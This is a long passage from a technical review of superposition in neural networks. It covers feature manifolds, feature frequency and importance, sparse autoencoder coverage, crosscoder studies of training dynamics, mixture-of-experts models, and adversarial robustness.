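|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding directions only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything else only | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Removing the directions in the second row, which make up more than 90% of the dimensions, lowered performance by about 6 percentage points at most. Nearly all of the computation depends on the coordinates, sines and cosines.

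The distinction is clear in these two networks because the experimenters controlled the data. In a language model, the months occur together in a seasonal pattern and the model also answers questions about calendar distance, so a circle of months could have both origins. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure follows the features' co-activation, but a match would not rule out that the model computes with the structure.

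### Circles without crowding

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts alone. They start from simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, whose vectors approximately encode a table *M* with one entry for every pair of words:

*M<sub>ij</sub>* ≈ log( *P<sub>ij</sub>* / (*P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*) )

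Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P<sub>i</sub>* and *P<sub>j</sub>* are the probabilities of each word on its own. The main axes of the embedding are the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues.

If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, each row of the months' part of *M* is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle a year and puts the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles and bends the circle out of its plane. If the association between months fell by a factor of e over half a year, the second pair would be about half as large as the first. For sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, the theory gives an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes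 matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of language models.

The months still formed a circle at moderate embedding dimensions after the team deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together. The team attributes this to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many other words. A word like "snow" still occurs with January and February, and enough such words can determine the order of the months without any direct link between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In that paper, the circle of fifths emerges in embeddings of musical chords because transposition and inversion leave the chord statistics unchanged.

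This derivation assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions for every pattern in *M*. The circle therefore doesn't depend on crowding, so finding one is not evidence of superposition. In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, the circle fades as the layer widens, because that network has to reconstruct each word separately, while word embeddings only have to reproduce how words co-occur. The two accounts therefore give different predictions for circles as language models grow. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that such structures stay stable across model families and sizes. This favours Karkada's account but doesn't settle the matter, since the vocabularies of language models still far exceed their widths.

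### Seven points or a ring

A feature manifold is a curved set of activations that encodes a continuous or cyclic quantity. The standard example is the weekday circle, but seven points alone don't show that the representation is continuous. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate points with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the first phrase shifted the representation of Monday towards Sunday and the second shifted it towards Tuesday, as expected if the representation is continuous.

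Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that it was small and not specific to clock times. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. They also prompted the model with sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation on "Wednesday" halfway to the next day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along the direction that separates late from early times changed it by one to two hours. That direction lies almost entirely outside the circle's plane.

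Other inputs also failed to fill the gaps between days. Prompts that hesitated between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it. In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days alike. After the team subtracted these shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

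Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at constant speed. Steering at layer 2 had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, so the model's behaviour changed in steps. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed the behaviour smoothly, which earlier work had taken as a sign of continuity. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They note that researchers don't yet fully understand why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes, and that a concept with seven values is unusually likely to look discrete.

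### Curves for continuous quantities

Quantities with many values are better candidates for true manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists only of tokens. It adds up the tokens' lengths and represents the count on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width, and the model places its estimates at right angles so that a flat boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. Interventions supported this account, and the researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

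Families of sparse latents cover the count curve, each latent responding to its own range of counts, like the place cells in an animal's brain that fire at particular locations. A ReLU latent has a single flat boundary, which can separate a short arc of the curve from the rest, so the latent can respond to counts around 40 and no others. If the counts lay on a straight line, it could respond to every count above 40 but never only to those around 40.

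Latents don't always cover a feature set neatly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found orderly families of latents for the depth of nested brackets in Gemma models, including one that fired only at depth zero. But the latents for number size responded erratically, although linear probes could recover the sizes from the same activations.

It is also unclear how much a model relies on any particular curve. In an experiment described in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), deleting a helix-shaped part of the model's representation of the character count at layer 5 hardly affected line breaking at familiar widths but increased the error on wider lines. An idealised helix also fitted the base model poorly across counts from 20 to 300, with an *R*² of 0.18. So a clean picture of a manifold may show only part of what the model uses.

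Feature sets can also form surfaces. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere according to their positions in the night sky. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that the angles between points on such a surface can encode the distance between two values along the surface. Angles between directions would then carry meaning, whereas the toy model treats every overlap as harmful interference.

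### One direction per feature

Manifolds contradict "one direction per feature" if the phrase means that every feature is a single line along which more activation means more of the feature. For example, no one direction represents the character count, and moving further along any direction doesn't represent a longer line of text. Prieto and colleagues similarly point out that doubling a stored cosine gives a different angle or an impossible value, not a stronger version of the same angle.

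In a looser sense, activations can still be sums of directions, because a point on a circle is itself a sum of two fixed directions, with the cosine and sine as their strengths. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis to describe activations as sums of many sparse features that may each occupy a few dimensions, with the subspaces of different features nearly at right angles to one another. Simple readouts can also still recover individual values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a curve that encodes a model's estimate of an average, and linear probes could tell its points apart at every layer.

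The revision may not be necessary for the weekdays. Prieto and colleagues produced their circle of months by compressing 12 ordinary one-directional features, and the seven clusters that Gupta and colleagues found would fit seven such features equally well. However, the choice of description changes the number of features, as it does for the books in Chan's library. Seven days arranged in a plane are in superposition if each day is a feature, but not if together they form a single two-dimensional feature.

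The toy model assumes that features are independent, but this fails for the days of the week in language models. If the toy model packed seven identical, independent features into a regular heptagon, all 360 orders around the circle would have the same loss. Language models put the days in calendar order, which only the relations between the days can explain. The toy model also predicts that correlated features tend to sit at right angles. That prediction is harder to judge, because it applies only when there are enough dimensions, and nobody knows how many are available to a given group of features in a language model.

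The core of the toy model, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and uses a ReLU to remove unwanted interference, is better supported. The network of Prieto and colleagues uses the same equations as the 2022 model, and when trained on real word statistics it still stored thousands of words in 800 dimensions, most of them readable only with the ReLU. The opposite pairs also reappeared among the artificial months once the layer was wide enough that the network no longer relied on the circle.

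## Feature frequency, importance and sharp transitions

The toy model also predicts which features a network stores. Rarer features should share dimensions more, and the network should drop features whose importance is too low for their density. Changes between these states should be abrupt as density or importance varies. They should also be abrupt during training, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy networks. To test these predictions in a language model, researchers need to know how often each feature is active and how much it matters, and both are hard to measure.

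### Rare features and rare neighbours

In the phase diagram, both features have the same density, so making one rarer makes the other rarer too. Features in a language model surely differ in density. Suppose that the two features in the earlier calculation have densities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and that the second has importance *I*. Storing them as opposites causes an error only when both are active, so the loss is (1 + *I*)*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>/6. Dropping the second costs *I*(*p*<sub>2</sub>/3 − *p*<sub>2</sub>²/4). The opposite pair has the lower loss when

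2(1 + *I*)*p*<sub>1</sub> < *I*(4 − 3*p*<sub>2</sub>)

For *I* = 0.1, the network should store the second feature when *p*<sub>1</sub> is below 0.11 if that feature is active half of the time, or below 0.18 if it is active once in a million inputs. The second feature's density matters much less than the first's, because the losses from storing and from dropping the second feature both shrink as it becomes rarer.

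This holds for opposite pairs because a ReLU removes negative interference. In a more crowded layer, some overlaps are positive, so other features raise the output for a rare feature when it is absent. As the feature becomes rarer, this error stays the same but the benefit of storing the feature shrinks, so the network should drop the rarest features first.

Guo and colleagues trained toy models on 10,000 equally important features that differed mildly in how often they were active. As the layer widened, the networks stored the most frequent features first and the rarest last. Frequent features also took up more of the layer's dimensions and received less interference. The rarer stored features had longer vectors and more negative biases, which filter out more noise. So making all features rarer increases superposition, but within one network the rarest features may not be stored at all.

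### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues also explain why equally frequent features go from partly stored to fully stored at a critical width. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. In their setup, the ratio of the two costs when all *n* features are stored is about

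*E* ln(*n*/*E*) / (2*m*)

where *E* is the average number of active features and *m* is the width. With 10,000 features and 50 active, the ratio is about 1/8 at a width of 1,000 and reaches 1 at a width of about 130. The formula is accurate only for layers well above the critical width, so the second figure is a rough guide to where the transition lies.

Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as the layer width *m* increases, and it is proportional to the number of active features. Above the critical width, the loss falls as 1/*m* and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. If a family of language models spans the critical width, its curve of loss against width should therefore bend there.

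Guo and colleagues did not look for such a bend, and all their experiments use the toy model. They cite two results from others' work on language models. The first is the MIT finding that loss falls roughly as 1/*m*, which would place those models above the critical width. The second is a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow "student" models to imitate a language model. When the students were narrower than a critical width of the same form, *E* log(*n*/*E*), their loss could not fall below a floor, which Guo and colleagues attribute to discarded features. Sarkar and Deka's study is the closest thing to a test of whether language models drop features. But nobody can count *n* or *E* directly in a language model, so the comparison depends on estimates of both. It also does not test the effect of importance, because the theory treats all features as equally important.

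### Stand-ins for density and importance

Researchers can count tokens exactly, but most features are not tokens. For a concept such as a chemical element, they can count how often its name appears in text. This count misses descriptions that don't use the name, and it includes other meanings of the word, such as the verb "lead" when counting the element lead.

Another stand-in for feature frequency is how often a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) latents are active, but this depends on the number of latents in the dictionary. The table uses the three SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. Dividing 300 by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens) gives an upper limit on their average density.

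| Latents | Live latents | One over the number of live latents | Average density of live latents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 9,100 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 39,000 |

The limit varies by a factor of about 11 across the three rows, although they all use the same language model. Even an exact average would be a poor estimate for a typical feature, because a few very common latents can account for much of the activity.

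Importance is even harder to measure, because a language model's loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token and has no separate weight for each feature. Researchers usually estimate importance by removing a feature and measuring how much the loss increases. But in the toy model, dropping a rare feature raises the loss by about *Ip*/3, so an average over ordinary text measures importance multiplied by density. To measure importance alone, a researcher has to divide by density or measure the loss only where the feature is present. This method also can't measure the importance of features the model has dropped, because there is nothing to remove, and those are the features that the second prediction concerns.

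The Anthropic team measured how removing latents affects particular predictions. Given the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, the model should prefer "sad" to "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effect on this preference, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Two of the most active latents, excluding those that fired on the start-of-text marker, had less effect. One responded to the word "alone" and the other to "be" in phrases like "want to be". How strongly a latent activates is therefore a poor measure of its importance. The measured effect also applies only to one prediction in one sentence, whereas a feature in the toy model has the same importance on every input.

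### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known result on frequency comes from the same SAEs. The team chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts had unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. For each concept, the team gave Claude a short phrase that mentioned it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether the description specifically identified the concept. The team estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

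Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents (third column of the table). When the team multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They inferred that an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

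The team trained all three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, so the shift in threshold from one in a million to one in 12 million must come from the SAEs, not from Claude. Like the toy network, an SAE can't represent everything. It has fewer latents than there are concepts, and a latent for a rare concept reduces its training loss less than a latent for a common one. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, and the frequency of the *r*-th most common concept falls as 1/*r*, as it roughly does for words, the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of latents. The Anthropic team speculated about a link of this kind.

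The team also noted that the SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's own. Concepts that are rare in one are therefore rare in the other, so the data can't show whether Claude represents rare concepts less well or the SAE saw too few examples of them. Training an SAE on text in which rare elements were common would help distinguish these explanations. A smaller problem is that a latent counts as dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in that sample, so some working latents in the largest SAE may count as dead.

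A missing SAE latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. The model may have features for the other boroughs that the SAE missed, or it may represent those boroughs by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

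Still, the match between the curves suggests that any frequency cut-off for representing concepts in this layer is lower than the frequencies the SAEs reached. If Claude had represented no concepts rarer than one in 3 million, the largest SAE would have found none of them, and its curve would not have lined up with the others. But the concepts were single words, and SAEs also find latents for single tokens in untrained transformers, where a word's identity passes through the layers. Latents for rare words may therefore be weak evidence of what the model has learned to represent.

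The chance that a concept has a latent also rises smoothly with the logarithm of its frequency, without a sharp border. A sharp border for each concept could still produce this smooth curve if the concepts differed in importance, which the team didn't measure.

### Jumps during training

In the 2022 toy networks, a feature's dimensionality tended to stay near one value, such as 2/5, and then jump to another during training. The loss fell slightly at each jump. Elhage and colleagues called these "energy level" jumps and suggested that the smooth loss curve of a large model might be made up of many such jumps.

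Researchers looking for jumps in a language model have to follow features across checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different latents. A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on the activations of several checkpoints. Each latent has one activation per token, shared by all the checkpoints, but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the latent is present at that checkpoint.

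Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. Some latents existed in the untrained model and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, with some reaching full strength abruptly and others gradually. Latents that responded to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those for repeated patterns and general context mostly formed after step 10,000.

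Ge and colleagues applied the 2022 formula for feature dimensionality to these latents. The latents' dimensionalities first fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M their total reached about 70% of the layer's width. This is the nearest equivalent to the toy measurement in a language model, but it can't show energy levels because a total hides jumps by individual features. As in the earlier comparison with random directions, a high total is also weak evidence of how the features are arranged. The crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents in 768 dimensions, and the same number of random directions would total about 99% of the width. The latents at the end of training were therefore less evenly spread than random directions, as in the maps of Gemma.

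The crosscoder can also create jumps. Ge and colleagues found a group of similar latents for repeated text that replaced one another during training, each appearing and disappearing suddenly. The number of these latents grew from three in their smallest dictionary to eight in their largest, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used just one of them. The model probably had one slowly changing feature, which the crosscoder split into several latents. Ge and colleagues report that this splitting is rare and mostly affects frequently active latents.

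A feature that jumped between two checkpoints would look the same as one that grew steadily over the gap. Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and Ge and colleagues used only 12 after step 10,000. The problem is worse in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares only two or three checkpoints at a time. It reports that detectors for specific tokens gave way to more abstract grammatical ones, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, but so few checkpoints can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

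*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also found that features change fastest early on, with latents in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M emerging, dying and reorganising about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used SAEs to compare checkpoints and model sizes, and reported that concepts emerge at clear thresholds in both. As with Claude, these thresholds may come from the SAE's dictionary, so they are weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

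*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder directly to the rows of the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints, which avoids having to choose a text sample. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change peaked together between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different family, the peak came at 1 to 3% of the first training stage and did not stand out clearly from chance (*p* = 0.12). The latents' growth patterns varied, and the mix depended on the settings. In Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% without the checkpoints before step 256.

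He and colleagues also found that the timing depends on the training setup. They trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Each fourfold increase in that speed halved the step at which the typical latent peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06. An abrupt change at a particular step therefore need not reflect a feature's frequency or importance.

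A sudden improvement in a model's outputs is an even less reliable sign of a jump. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last layer could classify subjects as singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. The information was present before the unembedding matrix could use it, so the model may have started to answer correctly only when the matrix learned to use it.

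### Support for the three predictions

The prediction that rarer features are more superposed has some indirect support from the neurons that compound words share in the Pythia models. Researchers could test it more directly with token vectors, whose frequencies and overlaps they know, but they would have to rule out another cause of overlap. As He and colleagues explain, training pulls the correct token's vector towards the model's final activation and pushes all the other vectors away. Rare tokens are seldom the correct one, so their vectors mostly receive the same pushes and could end up close together even in a layer with plenty of room. Overlap caused by crowding should shrink in wider models trained on the same text, which might help to tell the two causes apart.

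Nobody has tested whether language models drop features whose importance is too low for their density. Sarkar and Deka's student models are relevant to dropping in general, but testing this prediction requires knowing both the importance and the density of each feature, including features the model doesn't store. Researchers could set both by adding invented facts to the training text at chosen frequencies and varying how much each fact helps to predict later words.

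The evidence is weakest for abrupt change. No study has tested for it by varying a feature's density or importance in a language model. The crosscoder studies found both sudden and gradual feature growth during training, along with a burst of change near the start that many features share. None found a feature moving between fixed dimensionalities, which the toy model's energy levels would require.

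## Mixture-of-experts models and adversarial examples

Researchers can rarely control how often a feature occurs in a language model or how much it matters, but they can choose the model's architecture and training method. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in networks that run only some of their neurons on each input, such as mixture-of-experts models. They also expected superposition to make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, so they predicted that adversarial training would reduce superposition.

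### Why routing should reduce superposition

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every MLP neuron uses the same amount of computation on every token, even when its activation is zero. A neuron that responded only to Harry Potter would waste nearly all of that computation. Sharing the neuron among several rare features uses the computation more efficiently.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides the neurons of a layer into blocks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and runs only the highest-scoring few. If one expert in eight runs, the layer can have eight times as many neurons for about the same computation, as long as neurons that are needed together are in the same expert.

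Elhage and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a model uses compute only for neurons that activate, so superposition has no advantage. Suppose one neuron serves two unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, so that it activates on 1.99% of tokens. Two dedicated neurons would activate on 1% each, using almost the same compute without confusing the features. They would use more only on tokens that contain both features, where the shared neuron would have made an error anyway. Real MoE models run whole experts rather than individual neurons, so the case is too optimistic, but Elhage and colleagues expected a weaker version of the effect in practice.

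This reasoning applies only to neurons. The residual stream has the same width whichever experts run, so routing gives no reason to expect less superposition there.

### Toy networks with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, rebuilt the 2022 toy model with several experts, each with its own weight matrix and bias. They compared a dense network with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions to three MoE networks of the same total size, which had 4 experts with one active, 10 with two active, and 20 with five active. To measure superposition, they summed the squared lengths of an expert's feature vectors and divided by its number of dimensions. A stored feature has a length near 1, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension.

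The dense network had the most features per dimension. The MoE networks had about one feature per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts grew. That decline may be an artifact of the formula, which divides by the number of active experts. The paper describes the formula's weights both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the output. If they are probabilities, they add up to the number of active experts, and the division is correct. If they are shares, they add up to 1, and the division understates features per dimension by a factor of two in the 10-expert network and five in the 20-expert one. The comparison between the dense network and the 4-expert one holds either way.

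The dense network also had lower loss at every sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract's suggestion that MoE models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is too strong for these networks. The gap is expected under the 2022 argument, since an MoE network of the same total size does less computation on each input.

Chaudhari and colleagues also redrew the phase diagrams for two or three features in one or two dimensions. The dense networks again had sharp borders, but most borders were gradual in the networks with two or three experts. The 2022 idea of removing superposition by pushing a model across a sharp border would not work for a network without sharp borders.

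These experiments are a poor test of the forecast because their toy features were independent. Expert routing should help most when features come in groups that an expert can specialise in, as when a German passage needs many German neurons and no French ones. Chaudhari and colleagues do prove that an MoE network can avoid superposition altogether if it has one expert for every possible combination of active features. For 100 features with at most five active at a time, that would take more than 75 million experts.

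### Language models with experts

Studies of real MoE models have mostly measured how well single neurons track a concept. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in MoE models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. It proposes treating a whole expert as the unit of analysis, because the router sends each expert only a restricted set of related tokens.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also uses sparse probes, on 1 to 64 neurons, to compare MoE and dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The probes were more accurate on the MoE models, and the gap was still wide with a single neuron.

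Two choices in that study favour the MoE models. Like *The Expert Strikes Back*, it keeps the best-scoring expert, whereas a dense model has only one block of neurons per layer to choose from. It also tests each expert only on the tokens the router sends there, so the expert's neurons face less varied text than a dense model's. Matching the models by active parameters also gives the MoE model more neurons in total. This is consistent with the forecast, which is about what a model can achieve with a given amount of computation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of routing from that of having more neurons.

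The same study also used crosscoders to measure how cleanly latents for personalised behaviour separated from the rest of the model's activations, and these results were less uniform. MoE models did better than dense models of the same family, but Mixtral did worse than a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

In the 2026 comparison of neurons with transcoders, only Gemma 4 26B A4B had neurons that matched two-word phrases. This result may bear most directly on the forecast, because such phrases are the best-documented case of neurons in superposition, so a reduction in superposition should appear there. But this is only one MoE model, and neither probes nor phrase matches count the features in a layer.

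*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes MoE-X, a language model designed to be easy to interpret. Its designers forced the activations within each expert to be sparse and changed the router to favour experts with sparse activations. MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, and its designers report that it was more interpretable than sparse autoencoder latents. The result supports the view that competitive models with less mixing of features are possible, at least at the scale of GPT-2. Because of the design changes, it can't show what ordinary routing does.

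### How interference helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a network give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that interference gives an attacker a way to do this. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs through the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, *ε*, −*ε*, *ε*, ...). An attacker can slightly raise the inputs with weight *ε* and slightly lower those with weight −*ε*, and the effects on the first output add up.

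The size of the effect follows from the definition of feature dimensionality. If all feature vectors have length 1 and the attacker can change the input by a total length *c*, the best attack on one output changes the inputs in proportion to that output's row of weights. This moves the output by *c* times the length of the row. The squared length of the row is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself, which equals one divided by the feature's dimensionality, *D<sub>i</sub>*. The squared error on that output is therefore *c*²/*D<sub>i</sub>*, as long as the ReLU doesn't block the change. This error is twice as large for a feature in an opposite pair as for one with its own dimension, and two and a half times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

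In the 2022 experiment, the attacker could change the input by a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on attacked inputs, which reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks of 80% of the input's length, which are no longer small changes.

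"Toy Models of Superposition" is cautious about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks, because there were already good explanations that don't involve it. In the best-known one, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that are useful for predicting the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without changing what a person sees. To test this, they gave images wrong labels, altered each image slightly so that an existing network would assign it the wrong label, and trained new networks on the results. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered slightly towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The new networks classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the labels.

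In Ilyas's explanation, a network is fragile because it has learned fragile patterns in the data, whereas in the superposition explanation, overlap between unrelated features can make a network fragile even if every feature it uses is reliable.

### Tests on toy networks and image models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more standard, gradient-based attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

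They then examined versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for superposition. More robust networks had lower error at a given number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but robust networks may also ignore fine detail in the image, which would make their activations simpler and easier to reconstruct even if the overlap between features stayed the same.

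Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task without fragile patterns. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and a small network must name the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. When the network instead had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

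The attacks also matched the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the network is linear and the attack follows the gradient, which points roughly in that direction however the features are arranged.

Adversarial attacks on one network often work on another. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this happens because networks arrange their features similarly, and Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea. When the classes in their task were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data fixed the order of the classes around a circle, 98% transferred.

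For a more realistic test, the team trained image classifiers, mainly vision transformers, on four standard datasets. They placed a narrow layer just before the final classification, so that the directions for the classes had to overlap. They then measured whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the classes that it was not aimed at. These are the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

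| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The last column is good evidence that attacks exploit overlap where it exists, but the third column shows that they hardly needed it. Ten dimensions gave the ten classes room to be at right angles, yet the attack still reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The result rules out crowding among the classes as the main cause in these networks, but not superposition in general, because features in earlier layers may still overlap.

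The synthetic task shows that a network can be vulnerable without any fragile patterns in its data, so Ilyas's explanation can't cover every case. His experiment with wrong labels is harder for the superposition account to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. That seems to require different networks to arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson's team found similar arrangements in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch. But when the team started from a model already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. If attacks transfer because networks share arrangements, they should transfer poorly between these models, which would be a useful test.

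### Whether robust training reduces superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the forecast about robust training on more networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated each latent's share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is then

*F* = exp(−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

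*F* is 200 if 200 latents have equal shares, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. On 100 toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights. However, it inherits the autoencoder's weaknesses. The layer that represents only formality and friendliness has no superposition, but it would score 3 if an autoencoder covered its two dimensions evenly with six latents.

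In experiments on small image classifiers and ResNet-18, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some cases and lowered it in others. Elhage and colleagues' reasoning predicts a fall in every case. The number rose, up to double, in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Within ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

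These results count against the idea that a network must give up features to become robust. They are weaker evidence against the forecast about superposition, because a wide layer that goes from 50 effective features to 100 may still have more neurons than features. They could also be compatible with the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis, who used ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would expect robust training to reduce features there. The rise in some networks is also evidence against the 2022 suggestion that robust models are easier to interpret because they have less superposition. If that were the whole reason, the number of features should have fallen in every network.

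### Language models under attack

All of these robustness tests used toy networks or image classifiers. Bereska and colleagues measured effective features in one language model, Pythia-70M, but did not attack the model or train it to resist attacks. The number of effective features peaked in an early MLP layer, fell through the middle layers and rose again before the end. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their account also applies to large language models, and cite earlier work that found larger language models only slightly more robust than smaller ones.

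Text makes the question harder to study because an attacker has to replace whole tokens, not change them slightly. Researchers could avoid this by changing the embeddings directly. The rows of a language model's unembedding matrix act like the class directions in an image classifier, and their overlaps are easy to calculate. An attack that raises the score of one token should therefore also change the scores of unrelated tokens in proportion to their overlap with the direction of the attack.

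## Computing with more features than neurons

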